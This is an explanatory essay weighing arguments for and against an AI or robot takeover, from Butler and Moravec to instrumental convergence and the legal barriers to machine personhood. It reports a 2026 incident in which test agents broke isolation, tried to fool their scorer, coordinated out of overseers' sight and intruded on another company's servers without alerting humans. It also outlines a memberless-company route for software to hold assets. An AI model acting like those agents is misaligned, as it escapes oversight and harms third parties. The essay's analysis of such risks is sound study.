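# Could robots take over the world? The case against, and the objections to it

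## What a robot takeover would mean and how the argument began

A robot takeover is a hypothetical event in which machines gain control over human society and people cannot regain it. Novelists and film-makers have used the idea for a century, and since the 1980s engineers and philosophers have also debated it as a forecast. Some expect a takeover, and a few look forward to one. Others see obstacles: machines may not want power, they have no legal standing, they need people to keep them running, and people tend to resist their rulers.

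In this debate, "robot" has a broad meaning. Whitby and Oliver (2000), two British writers on artificial intelligence (AI), used the word for any intelligent artifact or artificial agent that acts on its own, which includes a program on a server. They also distinguished a takeover from overtaking, in which machines become more capable than people in some or all respects. Machines can overtake people without taking over. Chess programs, for example, surpassed the best human players decades ago without gaining power over people. Whitby and Oliver's own example was a machine culture so advanced that it keeps away from humans altogether.

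Whitby and Oliver described three kinds of domination. In tyranny, robots exert power directly over people who have not agreed to it. In cultural reliance, people care more about a comfortable life than about controlling their technology, come to depend on machines, and surrender power more or less willingly. In co-evolution, people and machines both change until the dependence is so deep that it might fairly be called domination. Co-evolution is the hardest of the three to define. In *A metaphor*, the closing section of their paper, Whitby and Oliver compared a takeover to a game of chess and found that co-evolution hardly fits the comparison, because it is no longer clear who is playing against whom.

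People already rely on machines in many ways, and most of this reliance is not a takeover. A hospital that depends on its computers can go back to paper, with some difficulty. Reliance becomes a takeover only when people could no longer reverse it if they tried, and this may happen without anyone noticing at the time.

Whitby and Oliver concentrated on tyranny, mainly for lack of space. They argued that if people can avoid tyranny, this "very strongly" suggests that they can also avoid reliance and co-evolution. That inference looks weak, because one of the main arguments against expecting tyranny is that machines may not want to rule, and reliance does not require machines to want anything.

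### Possible, probable, inevitable

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claims that a takeover is possible, that it is probable and that it is inevitable. Each needs different evidence. Describing a takeover without contradiction is enough to show that one is possible. Showing that it is probable requires some estimate of how likely each step is, and few good estimates exist. Showing that it is inevitable requires showing that every way of avoiding it fails, so one workable way refutes the claim.

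Whitby and Oliver concluded that a takeover is possible, "but neither inevitable nor probable". In *The possibility of robot domination* they point out that nobody can prove that accelerating technical progress is impossible, since a breakthrough might come tomorrow, and they see nothing absurd in the idea of a device that could tyrannise people. This shows only that a takeover is logically possible, as are many things that will never happen.

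The critics had more to say against the claim that a takeover is inevitable. *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* argues that forecasters go from saying robots could take over to saying they will, ignoring how people actually gain power and whether a machine would want it. A related argument concerns the comparison with chess, which has a closed board, fixed rules and two players who both want to win. The less the world resembles that, the less reason there is to think the cleverer player must end up with everything.

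The argument that a takeover is improbable is much weaker. Whitby and Oliver decline to discuss the technical odds or the forecasters' timetables because, they say, technological forecasting has always been extremely difficult. They argue instead that humans would have to make, and enforce, a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices before any of the three kinds of domination came about, and in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* they say they expect humans to choose better. They may be right, but a prediction about what governments, companies and engineers will do needs evidence about how they behave.

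A takeover that is "not probable" may also still be worth worrying about. Someone who puts the chance at 5% agrees with Whitby and Oliver on all three claims, but may think 5% is far too high for something that nobody could undo.

### From Butler to the replies of 2000

The argument that machines could take over is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, later known for the satirical novel *Erewhon*. Butler applied the theory of evolution to watches and steam engines. He suggested that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He argued that people were building their own successors, because they keep giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and he thought that ability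 would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He expected humans to end up like horses and dogs, well kept and probably better off than in their wild state.

Butler acknowledged that machines cannot reproduce, "feed" or repair themselves without people, so the end of mankind would leave them as badly off as people would be without their animals, or worse. He thought this dependence would last until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery. In his account, though, dependence does not keep people in charge, because the machines' needs bind more and more people to tending them. His letter to The Press ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. If anyone objects that people cannot do without machines, Butler replies that their servitude has already begun. The letter contains a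 good deal of mockery, and it is hard to say how much of it Butler meant. But it already includes the idea of cultural reliance, something close to co-evolution, and a flat claim that machine supremacy is only a matter of time.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the idea into an engineering forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He did not intend it as a warning, and the book's description, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, promises a "wonderful postbiological future" in which human minds might take part. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) loosely compared the development of machines to evolution. He likened the flexibility of industrial machinery without computers to that of a single-celled organism, and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected a thousandfold increase in computing power within the decade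 to bring robots level with reptiles, and another half century of growth to allow robots that learn like mammals.

The next step in the argument was Moravec's prediction, reported in the magazine interview *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), that robots would reach human-level intelligence by 2040 and then replace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth. Elon University's extracts from the interview describe how this would happen. Once one robot has learned a skill, it can pass it to all the others as fast as a program travels over a network, so the machines soon know more than any person. Companies move factories and research into space. Then one company goes bankrupt, its machines carry on unsupervised, and their descendants eventually come for the Earth's raw materials. Moravec compared the robots to children who succeed their parents, and did not count this as extinction. He also said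 that everything would depend on how people built the machines and wrote the corporate laws to control them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the outcome is unavoidable.

Moravec's timetable was not very firm either. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, but admitted that robotics had so far failed "rather completely" to live up to earlier predictions. He expected these robots to run on computers that carry out 100 trillion instructions a second.

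Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains in Kyoto, was more worried. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicted that the choice of a dominant species would divide world politics, and called for a world conference on the question. He coined "artilect", short for artificial intellect, for a machine far more intelligent than people. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) argued that nobody could trust one. An artilect would experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that worked. People would not be clever enough to foresee the effects of those changes, so they could never be sure that it would stay friendly, whatever moral code its makers had given it. He thought this was 20 to 50 years away, and doubted that a ban would come in time, since each country's military would fear the other side's "soldier robots".

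The 1990 essay concludes only that people cannot rule out hostilities. De Garis thought it more credible that artilects would surpass humans and leave for the stars without taking over. *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, makes a much stronger claim, forecasting that a war late in this century would kill billions. The war would be between humans, with "Cosmists" who want to build artilects fighting "Terrans" who want to stop them.

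Some of the paper's numbers show how forecasts of this kind work. De Garis assumed that the brain has 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each, and that each connection carries 10 signals a second, which makes 10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bit operations a second. A computer the size of an asteroid that stored one bit on each atom might reach 10^52, or 10^36 times as many. But these figures measure only switching speed, and he conceded that somebody would still have to work out how to make the computer intelligent. He had even less basis for his predicted death toll, which he got by extending the curve of deaths from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

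In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the bluntest forecast, telling readers to prepare for "a life of slavery". He argued that humans hold first place on Earth because of their intelligence, not their strength or speed, and will lose it when machines become more intelligent than they are. He rejected the reply that people can always switch a machine off, for two reasons. A country that switched off its automated defences during a war would be open to attack by an enemy that had not, and people already depended too heavily on the internet to turn it off. However, the only thing Warwick called certain was that machines will become more intelligent than humans. To conclude that humans will be enslaved, he also had to assume that the more intelligent party ends up in charge, an assumption he based on the position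 of humans among the animals.

The replies came quickly. Perri 6, a British social scientist whose surname is the numeral, argued in 1999 that robots could gain power only by becoming persons and full members of human society, which would hardly be a takeover. Malcolm, in *Why robots won't rule the world*, set up a web page to collect arguments against the idea. He called it "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. Whitby and Oliver were more polite and thought the predictions deserved an argued answer, partly because critics of AI were citing them to support legal limits on research.

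They also relied a little on the state of the technology. In the notes to the paper, Whitby (2000) described the technology as "very distant" from what Warwick, de Garis and Moravec envisaged, and recalled that AI had a history of impressive techniques that did not generalise.

### AI systems and expert opinion by late 2026

By October 2026 the technology was much closer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model by the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, though METR warns that its tasks cannot measure reliably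 beyond that point. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, under test and supposedly isolated, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest on its own scale. None of this amounts to a takeover, and success at half of a set of test tasks is a long way from running a country, but sceptics can no longer rely much on the argument that the technology is far off.

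Expert opinion is divided and depends heavily on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, so these figures are better read as signs of real concern than as measurements.

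Forecasters gave lower numbers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reports on a tournament with 169 participants, including 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-range questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist in the tournament put it at 3%. The question covered only extinction, so a takeover that left people alive would not count. The tournament took place in 2022 and the researchers' survey in 2023, well before Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra existed.

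Polls of the public have measured fear of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61% of American adults feared that AI could threaten civilisation, and the share was 63% in a Politico poll of September 2026. A person can have that fear and still think the event very unlikely.

### The barriers

Sceptics of a takeover can accept that machines will overtake people and still point to barriers that would keep machines from ruling. These are mainly barriers to tyranny, and they leave open whether control could pass to machines gradually and without a fight.

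1. Intelligence may not bring power, and machines may have no motive to seek it.
2. The law does not let machines own property, make contracts or hold office.
3. Even machines that could own property might gain more by trading with people than by robbing them.
4. Machines need electricity, spare parts and repairs, and people supply these.
5. People can refuse to hand over decisions, restrict what machines may do, or switch them off.
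6. Populations have often resisted conquerors and unwanted rulers, and machine rulers could expect the same.

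## Whether intelligence brings power, and whether machines would seek it

Warwick's forecast assumes that the more intelligent party ends up in charge. Whitby and Oliver objected that intelligence does not bring people to power, and that a machine able to take power might not want to. If either objection holds, machines could become more intelligent than people without ruling them.

### Does the cleverest party rule?

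In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, Whitby and Oliver call it "clearly false" that intelligence is enough to gain power. They argue that the most intelligent and the most knowledgeable people do not rule human societies, and did not in the past, because other factors matter at least as much. They leave those factors out as too complex for their paper, but examples include an heir's claim to a throne, a general's loyal troops, and a candidate's party and money. A physicist usually has none of these and cannot get them by becoming better at physics.

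They also doubt that "more intelligent" has a single meaning. Whitby sees no scientific reason to compare people and machines on a single scale of intelligence. A machine might write software far better than any person and still be poor at judging whom to trust.

This works well against Warwick's argument as he put it, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of intelligence. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor predictor of who scores the most points, but any of their teams would beat a team of ten-year-olds. Similarly, a king and his cleverer adviser are closer in intelligence than a person and a chimpanzee, so the history of kings and advisers may be weak evidence about the effects of a much larger gap.

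Warwick's own comparison, between humans and other animals, does involve a large gap, but individual intelligence doesn't explain human dominance. Humans dominate other animals because they pass on knowledge and act in large groups, and a person alone in a forest has no power over the wolves. Software has advantages here that no human genius has. Copies of a program can share whatever one of them has learned, as Moravec pointed out, and they do not sleep. A thousand copies running day and night work 168,000 hours a week, as much as 4,200 people on a 40-hour week, and they do more if each also works faster than a person.

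Hours of work do not amount to power either, since a company with 4,200 brilliant employees still has to deal with the law, its rivals and its suppliers. So Whitby and Oliver are right that intelligence alone is not enough. But an intelligent agent can work to acquire money, allies and information, and political history cannot show that agents with a large enough advantage in intelligence and numbers would fail to acquire them.

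### Perri 6's conditions

Perri 6 went further and argued that the idea of a takeover is incoherent. According to Whitby and Oliver's *The possibility of robot domination*, his argument starts from what machines would need besides intelligence. They would need vast knowledge of the real world, which takes a great deal of time and energy to acquire. They would need judgement, which he thought depends on analogy and lateral thinking as well as step-by-step analysis. They would also have to act together, which he thought was harder for purely rational agents than for agents with shared cultural values.

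This is why he thought that only "machine persons", full members of human society, could gain power. He expected them to rise by means and for reasons that people typically consider legitimate, so he did not count their rise as a takeover.

Whitby and Oliver called this a powerful argument but did not think it proved a takeover impossible, because knowledge that is hard to acquire can still be acquired. They also did not share Perri 6's conviction that purely rational machines would lack judgement or be unable to cooperate. In the notes, Whitby mentions computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The experiments suggested that some kinds of moral behaviour are entirely rational. If so, a programmer could build them into machines, which would then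 not need a human culture to cooperate.

The cost of acquiring knowledge also looks like less of an obstacle for software than it did in 1999, because a developer pays to train a model once and every copy has the same knowledge.

The last step of the argument is also weak because full membership of a society does not stop anyone from seizing power in it. Most dictators grew up in the countries they came to rule and shared their people's language and customs. Even if only machine persons could take over, some of them might do so by force.

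Perri 6 was more interested in the practical question of which decisions people should delegate to robots and digital agents. In *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), he assumed that these systems could already make socially significant decisions on their own.

### Why a machine might seek power

Whitby and Oliver think the most important thing that almost all of the forecasts leave out is motive. They suspect the forecasters of unconsciously projecting human motives onto machines. Gaining power over people would take a machine a great deal of effort, and it is not obvious why it would bother. A malevolent person might program a machine to dominate, but Whitby and Oliver regard human malevolence as a familiar and separate problem. Otherwise they see "no reason at all" to expect a machine to have or acquire such a motive. In *A metaphor*, they advise against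 giving machines any need or desire to start seeking power.

The best-known reply is that a machine could have reasons to seek power even if nobody designed it to want power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal would lead an advanced AI system to protect itself and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which he called instrumental convergence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek resources, power and their own survival.

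Suppose, for example, that a company runs an AI agent whose only goal is to finish a set of calculations by Friday. With the computers it has, its chance of finishing is 60%. With a second bank of computers, the chance would be 90%. If somebody switches the agent off on Wednesday, the chance is zero. The agent therefore has a reason to seek more computers and a reason to stay on. If its goal were instead to translate a library or design a bridge, the percentages would be different, but both reasons would remain. Neither requires the agent to enjoy owning computers or to fear death.

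Bostrom argued that even an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, which might include people. Such an agent could come into conflict with people because they own the computers and can switch it off.

### The philosophers' objections

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds it plausible that some of these things would be useful to a machine, but does not accept that the machine would therefore pursue them. He points out that being a billionaire might help him with his own goals, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway.

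The same point applies to the agent with the Friday deadline. Suppose it can get the second bank of computers only by taking them without permission, and its operators will switch it off if they notice. If the chance that they notice is q, the agent's chance of finishing is (1 − q) × 0.9 if it tries to take the computers and 0.6 if it does nothing. Trying is worthwhile only if q is below one third. If q is 0.4, trying gives a chance of only 0.54, so the agent should leave the computers alone, even though having them would help.

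Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if nobody knew anything about its desires. He treats the desires as a random draw from all possible ones, and looks for options that the agent is more likely to choose than if it picked at random. With four options, anything above 25% counts. Even on this generous test, he finds only three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later.

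The last bias, towards having more choices later, can be illustrated with two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to a room where the agent can pick any of three outcomes. If each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will take the second door three times out of four. But having more choices later is not the same as surviving, or as having money or power, and Gallow finds no general bias towards those. He concludes that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fear weakly at best. For plans to seek power, those biases conflict. An agent is more likely to choose such a plan because there are more of them, but less likely to because they leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision that a reader had put to him.

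Gallow's result depends on the assumption that desires are random, which he grants Bostrom for the sake of argument. Real developers train a system for particular tasks, and Gallow mentions the view that such a system is likely to want to do those tasks. Training could make the system safer than an agent with random desires, or more acquisitive if it happens to reward the system for gaining extra resources.

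David Thorstad, also a philosopher, has criticised the attempts to prove the point mathematically. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), makes the simpler objection that agents have several goals and are not always willing to sacrifice all the others for one. If q is only 0.1 in the example, taking the computers raises the chance of finishing from 60% to 81%. An agent that also cared about not stealing might decide that the extra 21 percentage points did not justify the theft. Thorstad says that anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that machines would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power.

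Other critics dispute particular steps in the argument. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of his thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow had sided with Bostrom on this. In an online discussion of that paper, one commenter replied that developers are likely to build AI systems that preserve their goals anyway, because humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. This seems a better approach, since what machines will want depends more on how people build them than on what rationality requires.

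Defenders of instrumental convergence also reply that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so nobody can call the downsides small without assuming something about the agent's desires. That is a fair answer for some downsides, but not for the risk of failure, q in the example, which depends on how well the agent can avoid notice, whatever it wants. If the agent is skilled enough to lower q from 0.4 to 0.1, an attempt that was not worth the risk becomes worth it.

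Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion through formal analysis. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The sceptics' objections are therefore weakest for the machines that would be most dangerous.

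### What the agents did in July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face gives some evidence of how AI agents behave when taking something they have no right to would help them with a task. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

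The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a message asking for ideas where other agents could find it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the same message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They spent much of their effort trying to find a way to fool the program they believed would mark their work. On 11 July about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face and gained access to private records and code.

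To find out why, Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
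| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its source code. METR thinks the attack was mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

Power over people is not among these motives, which gives Whitby and Oliver some support. But two thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials in general because these might be useful, even though their assigned task gave them no reason to seek another company's servers for their own sake. This is very close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no reason to expect machines to acquire such motives.

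The agents showed less interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task or end their run, so that others could learn from the result. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Several of these volunteers had already concluded that they could not pass, so they had little to lose. They seem to have valued survival mainly as a means to finishing the task. This fits the theory quite well, but it also means that a machine may readily give up its existence once surviving stops being useful.

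As for Thorstad's objection, the agents did show other concerns. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Breaking into one company is far from disempowering humanity, and the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

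### Collective action without membership

The incident also tests Perri 6's claim about cooperation. The agents divided up the work, appointed owners for shared resources and agreed on words for halting or vetoing a plan. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. The investigators did not notice any free-riding, in which an agent benefits from common work without contributing to it. Cooperation did sometimes break down, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

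Still, these machines acted together on a large scale without being members of human society. Perri 6 may have been half right, because they did have something like a shared culture. About 95% of them were copies of one model, a research system that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the investigators suggest that the copies may have understood each other's very terse messages because they were so alike. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. If so, copying and training made possible the cooperation that Perri 6 thought required a human culture.

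The agents did much worse on knowledge and judgement. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers, and they could have got full marks by submitting them. Instead they spent days on the problem and broke into another company, because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Perri 6 was right that real-world knowledge is hard to acquire, but the agents did harm without it.

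People disagree about how far to trust these findings. The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. One reader of the *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong, an online forum, called this reliance on the model unacceptable if models scheme together, because the method would then fail when it was most needed. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators come back twice for more data.

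The criticism matters most for the table of motives, which an AI system compiled and the investigators had no time to check carefully. It matters less for the intrusion itself, since Hugging Face has published its own timeline.

This was not the only such message board. On 6 July, before this test began, OpenAI had wiped an earlier board that its agents were using. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were in contact again. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May, and there are similar reports about other companies' agents. The investigation did not cover how the tendency arose in training.

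## How law shuts machines out of property, contracts and office

A machine that set out to gain power would need money, premises and people to work for it, but in most countries the rules for acquiring these exclude machines. The rules depend on legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans have this status, and so do many nonhuman entities, including the corporations, ships and municipalities listed in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026). The paper describes an orthodox theory, on which a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, and a rival theory, on which personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties. On the orthodox theory, a legislature could make a machine a legal person whether or not it was conscious, but legislatures have so far declined to do so.

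### How the barrier works

Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop for a small design firm, brings in $200,000, and wants to spend it on computers for its own project. The money belongs to the firm, because the agent cannot own anything. If the agent rents the computers in its own name, the supplier can take the payment and deliver nothing, since no court will hear a claim from a program. The agent also cannot sue to stop the firm from deleting it if the firm finds out. Nor can it vote or hold office to change the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, add that an owner may forbid an AI system from making any bargain that does not benefit the owner.

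Whatever the agent gains therefore goes to a person or a company, which a court can fine, order to pay compensation or, in the case of a person, send to prison. A machine that wanted to buy up an industry or pay a private army would need a lawful owner for the assets at every step, and any of these owners could refuse, keep the money or call the police.

### Bryson's case for keeping machines out

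Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, has argued for years that the law should stay this way. In her early essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that robots are property and that the people who make and own them must answer for what the robots do.

*Of, For, and By the People* (2017), which Joanna Bryson wrote with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, is largely about liability. If a delivery robot were a legal person and ran somebody over, the victim might have to sue the robot, and the company behind it could have left the robot with almost no money. Governments have benefited from a similar arrangement. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states with its own legal personality, ran out of money in 1985, and the English courts held that its member states did not owe its debts.

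Bryson's *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* also argues that anything a manufacturer can quickly replicate would, if given responsibility, become "a vector of power for capital". AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes the bans, concedes that a single company could create very large numbers of digital voters. Those voters could decide a close election. Joe Biden carried Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes, fewer than the number of agents in OpenAI's test of July 2026.

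The argument from copying is weaker against letting machines own property. A thousand copies that share $1 million still own only $1 million. Companies are easy to multiply too, and the law deals with this by letting them own property but not vote. Copying would still make a machine harder to hold to account, since one copy could run up debts and go bankrupt while another kept the money.

Bryson's case does not depend on her broadest claim, that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer. Even a machine that was fully a person's equal could be copied overnight, and its makers could still use it to avoid responsibility.

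### The law in late 2026

American states have begun to pass laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho was first, in 2022, with a law against granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". According to Liebman, its sponsor warned of trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Most of the debate was about the rights of animals and nature, and little of it concerned AI. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in an AI system.

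North Dakota and Tennessee, which AI Frontiers also counts as having banned AI personhood, have narrower laws. Liebman shows that North Dakota's legislators took the ban out of their bill in 2023 and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. Tennessee's law of April 2026 also defines "person". According to a summary by FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, the law makes clear that the word in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or any type of machine. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office among the reasons for the bill.

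More states may ban AI personhood. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to do so since 2022, often with nearly identical wording, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2. Ohio's would bar AI systems from marrying and from decision-making roles in companies. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has a reason close to Bryson's. He says in Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that he wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to Ohio General Assembly records.

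A legislature can repeal any such law, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it objects that every one closes the question of AI personhood permanently. The laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect, as AI Frontiers points out, is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

California has dealt with liability more directly. Assembly Bill 316 bars developers from defending a lawsuit by claiming that their AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). The law does not mention personhood, but it rules out an excuse that worried both Bryson and Claggett.

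Courts have also refused to recognize machines as inventors or authors. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the UK Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves one. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected his attempt to register a copyright with another of his systems as the author. It reasoned in part that copyright belongs first to the author, and that a machine cannot own property.

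These courts were interpreting patent and copyright law, and did not decide whether a machine could ever be a legal person. Their rulings also weaken the legal barrier slightly, because a machine's output does not always belong to somebody. A picture with no human author may have no copyright, in which case anyone can use it.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", liable for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies and people that supply and use AI systems. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a talking robot, Sophia,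 a citizen, but this was a publicity gesture with no known legal effect.

### Human fronts and companies without members

None of these laws stops a machine from acting through someone who has legal personhood. A willing person can open a bank account, sign a lease or sit on a board, and do whatever the machine suggests. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, a man ran for mayor in 2024 on a promise to let a chatbot make the decisions. He lost, but if he had won, the city's lawful mayor would still have been a human.

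Rules about who may hold a position do not cover this kind of influence. Ohio's bill would keep a program off a company's board, but it would not stop a director from signing everything the program recommends. British company law treats any person whose instructions the directors usually follow as a "shadow director". That rule does not apply to a program, because a program is not a person, though the human directors remain liable for what they sign.

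A front is still a poor substitute for legal rights, because the front can keep the money and the machine cannot sue. The machine has to rely on the front's loyalty, hope of further payments or fear of exposure. Franciscan friars in thirteenth-century England managed with a similar arrangement. Their rule forbade them to own property, so they lived in houses that others held for their use, although the courts did not yet enforce such promises. A machine with many fronts could also drop the disloyal ones. Legal exclusion makes it slower and riskier for a machine to accumulate wealth, but does not prevent it.

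Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has described how a machine could do without a loyal human front. His method uses the limited liability company, an American type of business that is a legal person and whose members can run it in almost any way they agree on.

1. A person founds a company and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, under which the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
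3. She transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company without a member.

If the company survives her resignation, it can own property and make contracts, and no human has the right to overrule the program. The program is still not a legal person, but it can act through the company, which is one.

The fourth step is the doubtful one, because the model statute that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that the operating agreement can set this rule aside, since the statute does not list it among the rules that an agreement cannot change. He also suggested making two companies the only members of each other, so that neither is ever without a member. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, argued in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) that courts would not accept this reading, because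 legislators wrote these statutes for people who do business together and did not intend to let software act independently. That seems likely, at least for the first such company to do something alarming. But the law professor Lynn LoPucki took the route seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and doubted that states would close it, because they compete to register companies.

No court is known to have ruled on the question, and the new statutes do not settle it. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, still counted a corporation, firm or company as a person. AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws do not address whether non-persons may run a corporation. The legal scholar Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI systems operate. A company without members might still need a human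 front, though a much less powerful one, because banks generally want to know which human controls a customer.

### Whom the law can punish

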